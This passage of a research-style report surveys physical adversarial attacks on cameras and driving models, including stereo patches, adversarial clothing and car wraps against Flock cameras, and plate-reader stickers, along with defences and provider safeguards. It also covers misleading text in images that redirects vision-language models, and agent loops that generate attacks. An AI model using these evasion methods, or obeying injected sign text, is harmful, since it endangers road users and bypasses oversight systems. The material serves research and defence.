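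The university names no product or manufacturer and gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether any car on sale brakes in response to stripes. Its tests included a real vehicle at its own facility, whereas Wang and colleagues tested four commercial systems as sold.

Other evidence suggests that plain repetition is less effective than this. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, describe the same ambiguity in matching, but when they put a simple repeated pattern in a small patch 7 metres away, the system estimated its distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. They concluded that an effective patch needs a more carefully structured design. The Florida team found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. Differences in the size, spacing and position of the patterns could account for the disagreement. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo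 Depth Estimation* (2025) builds the patch from a few general visual features instead of computing each pixel, although researchers still had to run many tests to find out which features matter. The experiments include a ground vehicle with industrial cameras mounted at the height of those on an SUV.

If stripes do work reliably, automation matters less for this kind of attack. Designing the pattern doesn't require an expert, although knowing where to put it might.

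The Florida team also developed two defences. One is a software change for conventional algorithms that detects repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. The other changes AI models so that they respond differently to such patterns. The university says the team tested both in simulation and on a real vehicle, but doesn't say how much they helped or whether they made the system slower or less accurate.

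### Adding sensors and models

An obvious protection is a second kind of sensor that the same pattern doesn't fool. Radar, for instance, can't recognize a printed stop sign. Few drivers seem to have this protection for road signs. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of them.

Thermal cameras can detect a pedestrian in the dark by body heat, but researchers from Florida and elsewhere found that heat sources can hide a pedestrian from them, create obstacles that don't exist or leave ghost images for minutes (Parker, 2026, *Not a Software Bug or Hack*). These attacks don't require access to the car's software. The team has warned some manufacturers but doesn't expect to learn whether they change anything, according to heise's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles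 can be tricked*.

A car with two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor 10% of the time, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attack that hides an obstacle has to fool both and succeeds 1% of the time, but an attack that makes a false one appear succeeds 19% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, hiding succeeds 19% of the time and appearing 1%. Compared with a single sensor, each rule lowers one attack's success rate by 9 percentage points and raises the other's by 9. As with memory, the manufacturer has to decide which error is worse.

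Adding models instead of sensors helped modestly in the simulator. When Fernandez and colleagues combined the answers of their three driving models, attack success fell by 8 to 15 percentage points but was still 58% to 64%. This required running three large models instead of one.

### Robust training and filters

Training on adversarial images improves ordinary detectors, but Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, consider it impractical for large driving models because it takes too much computation and makes the models worse on ordinary images. They instead leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter sorts images into clean ones, ones with a patch and ones with faint noise all over. It covers patches in grey, and for noise it adds words to the model's instructions that are meant to direct its attention back to the scene. The sorting program was developed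 from NutNet, the defence that left only 4% of genuine signs detected in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

The filter's measured benefit is small. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade Dolphins' answers about traffic signs. The filter raised the average grade across five attack levels, including no attack, from 52.5% to 56.3%. At the strongest level, it raised the grade from 50.9% to 53.6%, compared with 55.6% for the undefended model on clean images. The filter's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 74%, so it still makes many mistakes. Against the strongest noise attacks, the overall score improved slightly, but the score for questions about traffic lights, which a car must read correctly, fell from 59.0% to 54.8%.

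Peng and colleagues report that adding the extra instructions slowed the system only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second. Both speeds are far too slow for driving. At 0.44 frames per second, a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 30 metres between outputs.

### Separating signs from commands

The tests by Burbano and colleagues showed that a driving model that can read also needs a way to tell which writing to follow. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow misleading writing and how often they follow helpful writing. The paper's defence uses three separate model calls. The first writes down any text or symbols in the image. The second classifies them as a legitimate warning or an attempt to redirect the task. The third plans the action, following either the sign or the user according to that classification.

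The table shows results for GPT-4o against one of the more effective written attacks. The task was image editing, so the helpful writing was notices such as copyright warnings.

| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 53% |
| Conventional text recognition | 2% | 29% |
| Removing all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Three-step method | 1% | 86% |

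A filter that removes all text would block misleading text but also discard helpful text. Across seven models tested with a simple text overlay, the three-step method reduced the average rate at which they followed misleading text from about 4% to 1%, and raised the rate for helpful text from 19% to 88%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the models following helpful text more often. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 4% of the helpful text. DeepSeek's model still followed only 38% of the helpful text when the method was used.

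The method needs three model calls in sequence instead of one, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could be a problem in driving. It is also much weaker against attacks that don't use words. When an attacker with full access to the model added faint, computed noise to the whole image, the attack still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time against the method, compared with 3% to 8% against simple JPEG compression. The team's tests on street scenes, a robotic arm and a drone landing were individual demonstrations with no success rates. The written attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody searched for wording that would make the judging step accept a false sign as legitimate, though Burbano's search method would be a natural way to do so.

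### What the field tests leave out

Tests of whole systems are still rare. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* classifies attacks on autonomous vehicles by the failures they cause in the vehicle as a whole, and it draws on 21 papers. There is even less public evidence for systems other than vehicles, and some of it comes from informal demonstrations, such as the patterns for clothing and car wraps that Tsui (2026) describes in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*.

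The study by Wang and colleagues remains the best test of cars as sold, and it covers four models from 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers may since have changed the software, which could make the cars more or less vulnerable. The three attacks tested date from 2022 or earlier, before anyone had published the generator and agent methods. The team did all the runs at 5 mph in bright sunshine and recorded what the car's display showed, which may differ from what its automatic braking would do.

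Adding more runs would have been slow, because each run meant driving past the sign and circling back, and someone had to change the signs by hand. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, or about three minutes per run. The light also changes over a longer session, which affects the attacks.

That pace also limits an automated attacker learning from a real car. The search that Fernandez and colleagues ran in the simulator used 6,000 queries per patch, which would take 300 hours at three minutes each. An agent could more plausibly search on surrogates and try only the best candidates on the car. No one has published a test of this against a commercial vehicle, and existing results are little help in predicting the outcome. If each new pattern had an independent 5% chance of fooling a given car, all six patterns in a test like Wang's would fail 74% of the time, and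 the car would look secure. With sixty patterns, all would fail only 5% of the time.

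## Reported cases and surveys of practitioners

On 7 August 2026, a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in a loud geometric pattern drove past a surveillance camera at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, designed the pattern with AI and reported that the camera's software did not recognise the Yaris as a car. The camera came from Flock Safety, a US company whose products read number plates and log a vehicle's make, colour and visible damage. More than 5,000 American communities and 4,500 police agencies use them, according to company figures in Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*.

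### How Swearingen made the patterns

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. As TechSpot describes it, the program draws a pattern and runs detection software on an object covered with it. If the software still finds the object, the program changes the pattern and tries again, and over many rounds it learns which visual elements confuse the detector. Swearingen started with a small test lab at home, aimed at one public detector at a time. A year later he had run about 31 million trials, and the program was turning out new patterns every minute. He used AI to help build the program as well, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*

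Running that many trials on a street would take about 180 years at three minutes each, the pace of the road tests by Wang and colleagues. Trials on a computer are fast but require a copy of the detector. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that Swearingen had full access to the models' weights. He also simulated the printing and the camera.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog's summary of the project's research page, lists eleven target models: five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Most are public, but one of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. Getting a model to work against, the second of the six steps in a printed attack, therefore looks easier for surveillance cameras than for cars. Cameras hang on poles and are sold second-hand. The security researcher Jon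 Gaines bought a used Flock camera online and got into its internal data, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* Flock accepted his findings but said that doing this with cameras in service is less straightforward, and that its system has never suffered a real breach.

On the detector taken from a real camera, Swearingen's best result was 148 misses in 240 simulated tests, or 61.7%. On YOLOv5 it was 90%. Both figures are for garments on people, not for the Yaris, although some press reports put them side by side. According to hamradio.my, the project tests patterns on people it did not use in the search and compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, because any covering hides part of the body. That is a better control than many published studies have. But the blog gives no result for the black garment alongside the 61.7%, so it is unclear how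 much the pattern itself contributed.

TechSpot reports that the program has defeated all eleven models, but only with different patterns for different models. Swearingen told Fast Company that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for one pattern that works on many. Someone who walks past several makes of camera in a day would need such a pattern.

### The car test in August and in September

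The first reports relied on Swearingen's account that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the YouTube channel that presented the car, had not yet released its video. The project published no alert logs from the camera, and no outsider audited the result.

The video came out at the start of September and showed weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera's software was over 90% confident that it saw a vehicle when the car had no wrap. With the bodywork wrapped, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which makes the car undriveable in ordinary traffic.

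Even that success is hard to interpret. Carscoops mentions no test with plain vinyl over the same surfaces. Covering the windows might have lowered the software's confidence regardless of the print, because windows help make a car recognizable. The wrap also needed a smaller drop in confidence than the garments did. Swearingen said that the camera saves no picture if its confidence is under 75%, so the wrap had to lower it by about 15 points. In an example on the project's site, the software detected a person in an ordinary T-shirt with a confidence of 0.89, which had to fall below 0.25.

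Other evidence complicates the claim that the camera saves no picture. In September, a group of hackers took down a Flock camera and passed its data to journalists. According to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), the device took between about 28 and 100 photographs whenever something moved into view, and only then selected which parts to keep. A car that the detector misses could therefore still be in the pictures for a while. If the company keeps them, it could find the car later with improved software, and the wrap would only have delayed detection.

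### Buying a pattern

Swearingen's customers do not need the career in security, the year or the large amount of computing time that he had. In the week of the conference he opened a Kickstarter campaign for T-shirts, sweatshirts, neck gaiters, stickers and patches, in runs of 50. Vehicle wraps are not for sale yet. The campaign's goal was $5,000, and it had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company wrote about it. Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* later put the total at nearly sixteen times the goal, or about $80,000, enough for roughly a thousand hoodies at the price Centrum.cz gives.

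People who buy a finished pattern do none of the specialist's work, whereas every image generator and agent in the published experiments left some of it to the user. Buyers also can't check whether the pattern works. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them, and sells some buyers a pattern that nobody else has. This secrecy makes sense given Gilmer and colleagues' point that a defender can prepare for any attack that supplies samples in advance. But it also prevents independent testing. And because the shirt does not stop the recording, customers give the operator a sample each time they wear it in front of a camera.

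The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. The history of these products supports his concern. The artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles against face detection in 2010 and now warns that they no longer work, according to Assodigitale. In 2019 the designer Kate Rose sold clothes covered in imitation number plates, meant to feed false readings to plate readers. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* covered their debut at Def Con, and Rose told Digital Trends (2019) that her shirts might stop working within a couple of years. A shirt that works on a slim model facing the camera may not work on someone in a wheelchair, and VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers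 thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reported a call for trials on people of different heights, weights and body shapes, and on people with mobility aids.

Some sellers acknowledge the limits of their products. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert sells a shirt with a pattern he derived from published research, and states that no pattern defeats every system. He demonstrates the shirt on a public detector and makes no claim about government systems because outsiders can't test them. He presents the shirt partly as a visible protest, which it can be even if it doesn't fool a camera.

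### Number plates

The musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan attacked a later stage of the same cameras, which first find the plate in the picture and then read its characters. Jordan showed that a little noise, which people hardly notice, can make the software fail, according to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*. He put the noise on a clear sticker over the plate. Carscoops wrote that a police officer driving directly behind the car probably wouldn't notice the sticker.

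The two attacks have opposite weaknesses. The Yaris is conspicuous, and in a town with only one such car, a witness could describe it without the plate number. The sticker is discreet, but tampering with a plate is an offence in many places, and a Flock camera that can't read the plate still records the car's make, colour and dents. A working wrap would hide the whole vehicle from the software, including those details.

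A tool called Scarecrow now automates attacks on plate readers. The user provides a photograph of the plate, and the tool generates a pattern for that plate to make on a 3D printer. Its makers claim, according to The Blaze, that it lowers a plate reader's confidence from 0.84 to zero. No independent measurement supports this so far. If the claim holds outside the makers' own tests, users need no skill beyond operating the printer.

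### Privacy and evasion

Jordan and Swearingen both say they want to protect people from tracking. Jordan compares a dense network of such cameras to a GPS device secretly attached to a car. Swearingen says his project came partly from his unease at attending a protest where cameras might have tracked him, and that people should be able to "opt out of being tracked".

People have good reasons to be concerned about license plate cameras. Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran, and Crystal Arrington sued over the 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. Neither was wanted for anything. *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the suit alleges the cameras logged Schmidt 526 times between mid-February and early July, and Arrington 849 times. The digital-rights group EFF has documented police using plate readers for matters as small as noise complaints. In The Drive's *I reported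 on Flock's cameras. Now I'm one of the system's mistakes*, a journalist describes how police surrounded him and his wife after errors by officers and by Flock's system made it look like he had stolen a $155,000 Range Rover.

Albert, Penney and colleagues, including Schneier, set out this position in a scholarly paper, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They argued that attacks on machine-learning systems can serve socially desirable ends, and that defences against them can help a government suppress dissent or keep outsiders from investigating its systems. On this view, whether a more robust detector is an improvement depends on who operates the camera and what the people in front of it can do about being watched.

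There is a good case against these patterns, since police use the same cameras to look for stolen cars and wanted people, and the patterns work for anyone who wears them. Journalists at Auto.cz expect authorities to ban such wraps on the grounds that they could help criminals. People selling the patterns on Kickstarter cannot tell a protester from a burglar, and a missed alert harms a third person, such as the burglar's next victim. Flock told the hackers who took down its camera that removing or tampering with its equipment is illegal, and that they had not used its channel for reporting weaknesses. That reply addresses what the hackers did, but not patterned shirts, which don't involve touching the equipment.

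How much each side gains depends on how often the pattern works. If a pattern hid a car from each camera 61.7% of the time, independently (the best simulated result for clothing, and a generous figure for a car), Schmidt's 526 records would fall to about 200. That is still more than one a day and enough to show where he lives and works. A wanted driver who had to pass ten cameras would escape all of them only 0.8% of the time (0.617¹⁰ ≈ 0.008). The pattern most benefits someone who has to get past a single camera once, who is more likely to be a burglar than a commuter. If a pattern worked 99% of the time, Schmidt would be left with about five records, and the wanted driver would escape all ten cameras 90% of the time. Better patterns would therefore help both fugitives and people who want privacy, while the weak ones now on sale do little for either.

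Many opponents of the cameras use simpler methods than patterns. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reports that Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, stands beside a busy road a few times a week and blocks a Flock camera's view with a yellow sign on a long pole. Others vandalise the cameras. These methods protect every driver who passes, not just the driver of a wrapped car.

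### Attacks with victims

Swearingen and Jordan tested their patterns in public and hurt nobody. The clearest case of a perception system's failure causing large losses to others is one that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue records as a camera hijack, which involved no adversarial pattern. From 2018, two people in China used false identities to pass the face check of a local government tax system, set up a shell company and issued fraudulent tax invoices through it. MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million. The case became public in 2021.

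The two bought personal data and sharp photographs of faces on the black market and used software to turn the photographs into short videos of the faces blinking and moving. They then fed the videos to the tax system through a modified phone, in place of the phone's camera feed. The face-recognition model correctly matched the faces to the people whose identities the two had stolen. Training it on adversarial images would have made no difference, because the system failed to detect that the videos did not come from a live camera.

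In a cruder fraud from the catalogue, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He got past the automated identity check run by the company ID.me by using forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. The check correctly matched his face to these photographs. He collected at least $3.4 million.

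Both cases fit the earlier description of a fraudster working from home, and both began before image generators were good. In 2018 fraudsters had to buy software to animate a stolen photograph, and as of 2026 common tools do it better. However, feeding a system false video is a different attack from showing it a printed pattern, so a manufacturer's fix for one does not protect against the other.

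ATLAS also includes exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. In one, MITRE's own team used physical patterns to make a commercial face-identification service misidentify one person as another. Counting these exercises together with the frauds would overstate the number of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, relies largely on press reports, so it is unlikely to include an attack that no journalist hears about.

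### What practitioners have said

Surveys can uncover attacks that never appeared in news reports, provided someone in the company noticed them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their main worry was poisoned training data rather than doctored inputs.

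Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had met and the ones they feared. They found no feature of an organisation that predicted whether it had been exposed to threats. Practitioners' judgements of the danger varied with their knowledge of the subject, which is a reason not to treat their answers as a measure of the danger itself. A follow-up with 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), found that attackers in research papers often have more access than they would to the systems companies run. That agrees with the road tests, where patterns computed on public detectors mostly failed on cars whose software was private.

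These surveys are too small to settle how common attacks are. If none of 139 respondents had seen a printed attack on a camera, the true share among comparable practitioners could still be about 2%. For a survey of 28 organisations, it could be 10%. The respondents also worked on many kinds of machine learning, and few had probably run street cameras or driver assistance. All three surveys predate the agents and most of the generators described earlier, so they can serve as a baseline but provide little evidence about how common attacks are now.

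### Why so few incidents are on record

A recorded incident is the last link in a chain:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as attacks × share reported

Each share here is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. Two hypothetical cases show that very different numbers of attacks can produce the same record.

| Hypothetical case | Attacks | Noticed | Recognised | Reported | Recorded |
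|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks, good records | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Many attacks, poor records | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1 |

Which row is closer to the truth probably depends on the attacker. If a false road sign causes a collision, police and insurers will come to the scene, and somebody may photograph the sign. A fraud leaves a loss in the accounts, though a bank may prefer not to disclose it. The only trace of a successful hiding attack on a surveillance camera is a missing entry in a database. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that patterned road signs are rare, but it is poor evidence about how often people use patterned clothing.

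Ordinary faults make a missing entry even harder to spot. In about 21 days, the Flock camera that the hackers took down photographed more than 50,000 vehicles and logged about 27,000 errors from lack of storage space, as well as crashes and reboots, according to The Blaze. It also mistook bumper stickers for number plates, and once did the same with a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag. The town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, as Tsui notes. An operator who finds a car missing from the record, or its plate garbled, has several ordinary explanations to consider before suspecting a sticker.

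An operator could measure what share of attacks its staff report. The simplest way is to stage attacks by sending 100 cars or pedestrians with known adversarial patterns past working cameras without telling the staff. The operator then counts how many the staff report. If they report five, the real number of attacks is likely to be about twenty times the number they normally report.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of raw pictures. The sample has to come from everything that moved past the camera, because the detection records would omit the attacks that worked. If reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles and found no pattern, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. For the camera with 50,000 vehicles in three weeks, that still allows up to 50 vehicles with a pattern. Reviewers would notice wraps and garish shirts, but they would overlook Jordan's sticker, as a police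 officer would.

When there are two independent sources of reports, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose a review of pictures finds 30 attacks, police reports contain 20, and 3 are on both lists. The police reports include a tenth of the attacks found in the review, so their 20 cases suggest a total of about 200. If 18 were on both lists, the estimate would be about 33, and the two lists together would be nearly complete. Conspicuous attacks are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires operators and police to keep lists and share them.

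## Safeguards on image generators and agent frameworks

A company that runs an image generator or a language model as an online service receives an attacker's request before anyone prints an adversarial sign or wears an adversarial shirt. The company can refuse the request, mark the image, keep a record or close the account. The value of these safeguards depends on whether they can detect an attack on a perception system, whether the user can get the same output elsewhere, and whether they also block people who test these systems for legitimate reasons.

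### Filters on prompts and pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters at several points in ChatGPT's image generator. First, a language model refuses requests that break the company's policies. A second model, which handles both images and text, then checks everything the user has supplied, such as a photograph to edit, and later checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

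OpenAI tested the filters with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An attempt could end in a harmless picture, a block, or a forbidden picture on the user's screen. The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's results for Sunburst, one of the two models it tested. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the share of attempts that the filters blocked, excluding attempts that ended in a harmless picture.

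| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Blocked, as a share of the last two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

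Of the categories shown here, the filters did best on sexual content, which is visible in the picture itself, and worst on wrongdoing, where the harm often lies in how someone later uses the picture. The percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts for sexual content and seven in 245 for wrongdoing. Those numbers are small, but the gap between 99% and 78% is too wide to be due to chance.

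None of OpenAI's categories covers attacks on perception systems. A picture of a stop sign in the wrong colour with a nonsense word on it contains nothing forbidden, so the filters would probably pass it. The picture is harmless on a screen or in a children's book, but it becomes dangerous when someone prints it at full size and puts it up beside a road, after all the filters have run.

OpenAI could write a rule for adversarial images. As a precaution, it already applies a special biological-safety policy to all of its image generator's inputs and outputs, although the generator tested below the company's threshold for high biological risk. But a model enforcing such a rule would have to recognise adversarial images. An altered stop sign is an attack because of how a detector responds to it, and a language model can't reliably predict that response from the picture.

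The test also doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, because every prompt in it was meant to produce a forbidden picture. OpenAI has since moved on to another version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, which has a separate card on the company's *Deployment safety* page.

### Comparing a detector with human judgement

A company could look for the attack directly by running a detector on each finished picture. The check would flag an image x when

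D(x) ≥ θ and H(x) < δ

D(x) is the detector's confidence that the image contains, for example, a stop sign. H(x) is a second model's estimate of the share of people who would see a real stop sign in it. The company sets the thresholds θ and δ. The detector classifies an image that passes both tests as a stop sign, but people see something else.

This is a proposal, and OpenAI's card describes nothing like it. The difficult part is H. When Sato and colleagues showed people photographs of real stop signs, only 65% of the answers were yes. A model trained to imitate individual answers would disagree with the detector about roughly a third of genuine signs. Training it on the majority's answer would avoid that problem, but the result would still depend on how the researchers worded the question.

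The nearest thing to a measurement comes from text-recognition software that Sato and colleagues designed as a defence to run in the car. It caught 92% of the stop signs with altered text that one image generator produced, and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate stop signs. A generator company could run the same software on its own output, but the volume of images would be a problem. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says its generators produce more than 3 billion images a week, a figure nobody has audited.

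Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector finds a stop sign in one of every 1,000 of those images, and that 300 of these 3 million pictures are attempted attacks. The check would catch 276 of the attacks and flag about 120,000 harmless pictures, so only one flag in 436 would be correct. At 30 seconds per flag, human review would take about 1,000 hours a week. The true rate of false alarms would probably be higher than 4%, because Sato's legitimate images were ordinary stop signs. People also ask for cartoon signs, toy signs, party invitations and signs with a joke on them, which look unusual but are harmless.

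A company could review only the accounts that collect many flags. This would reduce the number of reviews and might expose an agent that generates and scores hundreds of signs. But it would miss a vandal who needs only one picture, and it would single out manufacturers' testers because they need thousands.

Hiding attacks are harder to check because the picture itself contains no object for the detector to miss. The company would have to paste each image onto photographs of people or vehicles and see whether the detector still found them. It would also have to compare the results with those for a plain patch, since even a grey one sometimes fools a detector. Testing every generated image this way, including ordinary pictures of dogs or flowers that someone might print on a shirt, would be very expensive.

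The check would also be dual-use because it computes whether a picture fools a detector, which is the feedback that made MAGIC's loop effective. A company running the check would have to keep the scores secret, which would make it harder to explain a wrongful block to the user.

### Provenance marks

OpenAI marks the images it generates in two ways to show where they came from. One is a record stored with the image file, which follows the industry standard C2PA. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, embedded in the image itself. Neither mark prevents misuse, so both help only if someone checks for them later.

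Printing an image removes its C2PA record because the record belongs to the digital file. A watermark in the pixels could in principle survive printing, and engineers have built other invisible marks that a phone can read from a printed photograph. OpenAI reports no test of SynthID on prints, so its card gives no basis for assuming that the watermark survives.

Watermarks are harder to read from a distance. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the false signs were as small as 60 pixels across in the street photographs, while a generated picture 1,024 pixels wide and high has about 290 times as many pixels. At the smaller size, the faint differences that make up a watermark would mostly average out, and the printer, the weather and the camera could degrade them further. An investigator who holds a phone up to a confiscated sign has a much better chance of reading the watermark than a car 30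 metres away.

If a car could read image generators' watermarks, it could treat any stop sign that has one as suspect and still accept genuine signs, because no road authority makes its stop signs with an image generator. But the car's maker would need software to read every company's watermark, and the lack of a watermark would not show that a sign is genuine, because patterns made from a detector's gradients don't have one.

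The rule doesn't work for clothing, because many people will wear shirts with generated pictures on them. A surveillance system that treated every marked shirt as an attack would mostly flag harmless ones.

One clear advantage of marks over filters is that they don't interfere with testing, so a manufacturer can print and photograph as many marked patches as it needs. The most plausible use for marks is after an incident, when police could identify from a readable mark which company's records to request.

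### What the usage policies prohibit

A company's usage policy sets the rules its staff and filters are supposed to enforce. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the Claude models and has a longer list of examples. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) groups its prohibitions under four headings, which 9to5Google lists. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives phishing and malware as examples of compromising security, and allows exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work.

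| Company | Closest prohibitions | Room for testing | Perception attacks named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system or property; "unsolicited safety testing" | Exceptions for approved partners, case by case | No |
| Anthropic | Disrupting transportation systems; exploiting weaknesses or bypassing security controls without authorisation | Systems the user owns or operates, the owner's permission, or a bug bounty or disclosure policy | No |
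| Google | Compromising the security of others' services | Some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses | Not in the four headings |

The general wording already covers the worst cases. Someone who makes false signs so that cars brake on a motorway is disrupting a transportation system, whatever the method. A fraudster breaks Anthropic's rule against fake identity documents and OpenAI's rule against impersonation before trying to fool a camera.

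Patterned clothing is a harder case. Anthropic counts monitoring tools among the security controls that users may not bypass without authorisation, but that rule is in a section on computer and network systems, and wearing a shirt doesn't involve accessing a network. OpenAI also prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and Anthropic prohibits facial recognition and tracking people without their consent, though both allow exceptions through agreements with governments. A protester who asks Claude for help hiding from a face-recognition camera therefore wants protection from a kind of system that Anthropic's ordinary customers may not build with Claude.

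OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing could affect researchers more than attackers. The policy doesn't define the phrase. It may refer only to tests of OpenAI's own products, but a broad reading would cover anyone who tests a car without its maker's invitation, as outside researchers often do.

Naming perception attacks in a policy would make it clear to the people who write filters and review accounts that handling such attacks is part of their job. It would also let a company state which tests it allows, though it wouldn't make the attacks easier to detect.

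### Refusals and proof of permission

A language model that runs an agent framework gets more information about the user's purpose than an image filter does. In a loop like MAGIC, the model receives the photograph of the street and the result of every attempt, and it could refuse at any stage. But a manufacturer's tester would give it the same photograph and instructions as an attacker.

The models in the published experiments, such as GPT-4o in MAGIC, mostly did as the researchers asked. But those experiments measured attacks, not refusals, and the models are now old. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a refusal rate for such requests in its usage policy, so it is unclear how current models would respond.

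When a company can't tell from a request whether the user is a tester or an attacker, it can ask for proof that the user is allowed to test the target. OpenAI does this in Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for security professionals. Its published rules for GPT-5.5 limit the scheme to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. They define cyber abuse as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. NIST's taxonomy classes a doctored road sign as an integrity attack, so the definition could cover doctored signs, although OpenAI doesn't mention this possibility.

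Proof of permission works well when the target is a website, because the owner can show that he controls the address and the company can see whether the agent's traffic goes there. It works badly when the attacker uses a surrogate, such as a public detector. Anyone may test a public detector, so the user's permission is genuine, but the company cannot tell from it which camera he plans to fool. The check is useful only if the agent contacts the real target, for example when it submits pictures to a bank's identity service. It therefore works much better against online fraud than against attacks that use road signs or clothing.

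Some honest people also have trouble proving they have permission. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented the cars they tested. It is unclear whether Anthropic's exemption for systems that a user "owns or operates" covers the driver of a rented car, because the manufacturer still controls the software. A researcher can settle the question by asking the manufacturer for permission, but the manufacturer may refuse.

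### Vetted access

Companies have developed vetting further for computer security than for perception systems. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to find its weak points. In August 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes as highly compliant with requests for authorised vulnerability research.

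OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* illustrates how the tiers differ with a request for a tool that bypasses the password protection on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, complied. The Blue model, the default model and an earlier Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, all refused. The example concerns software, and it shows what a model will do for an approved user but doesn't measure how much misuse the vetting prevents.

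Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
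| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic prohibits physical-world damage in every tier and doesn't mention perception systems in any of them. A car manufacturer's team could probably qualify for Red Team Access. The manufacturer would have to name the team's leader, document its security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for members' certificates in offensive security, which computer-vision engineers may well lack, but it accepts published research or a redacted test report instead.

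Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include developing attack tools. A university can apply as an organisation, but if its researchers test cars without the manufacturer's cooperation, they have nobody to confirm that the tests are authorised.

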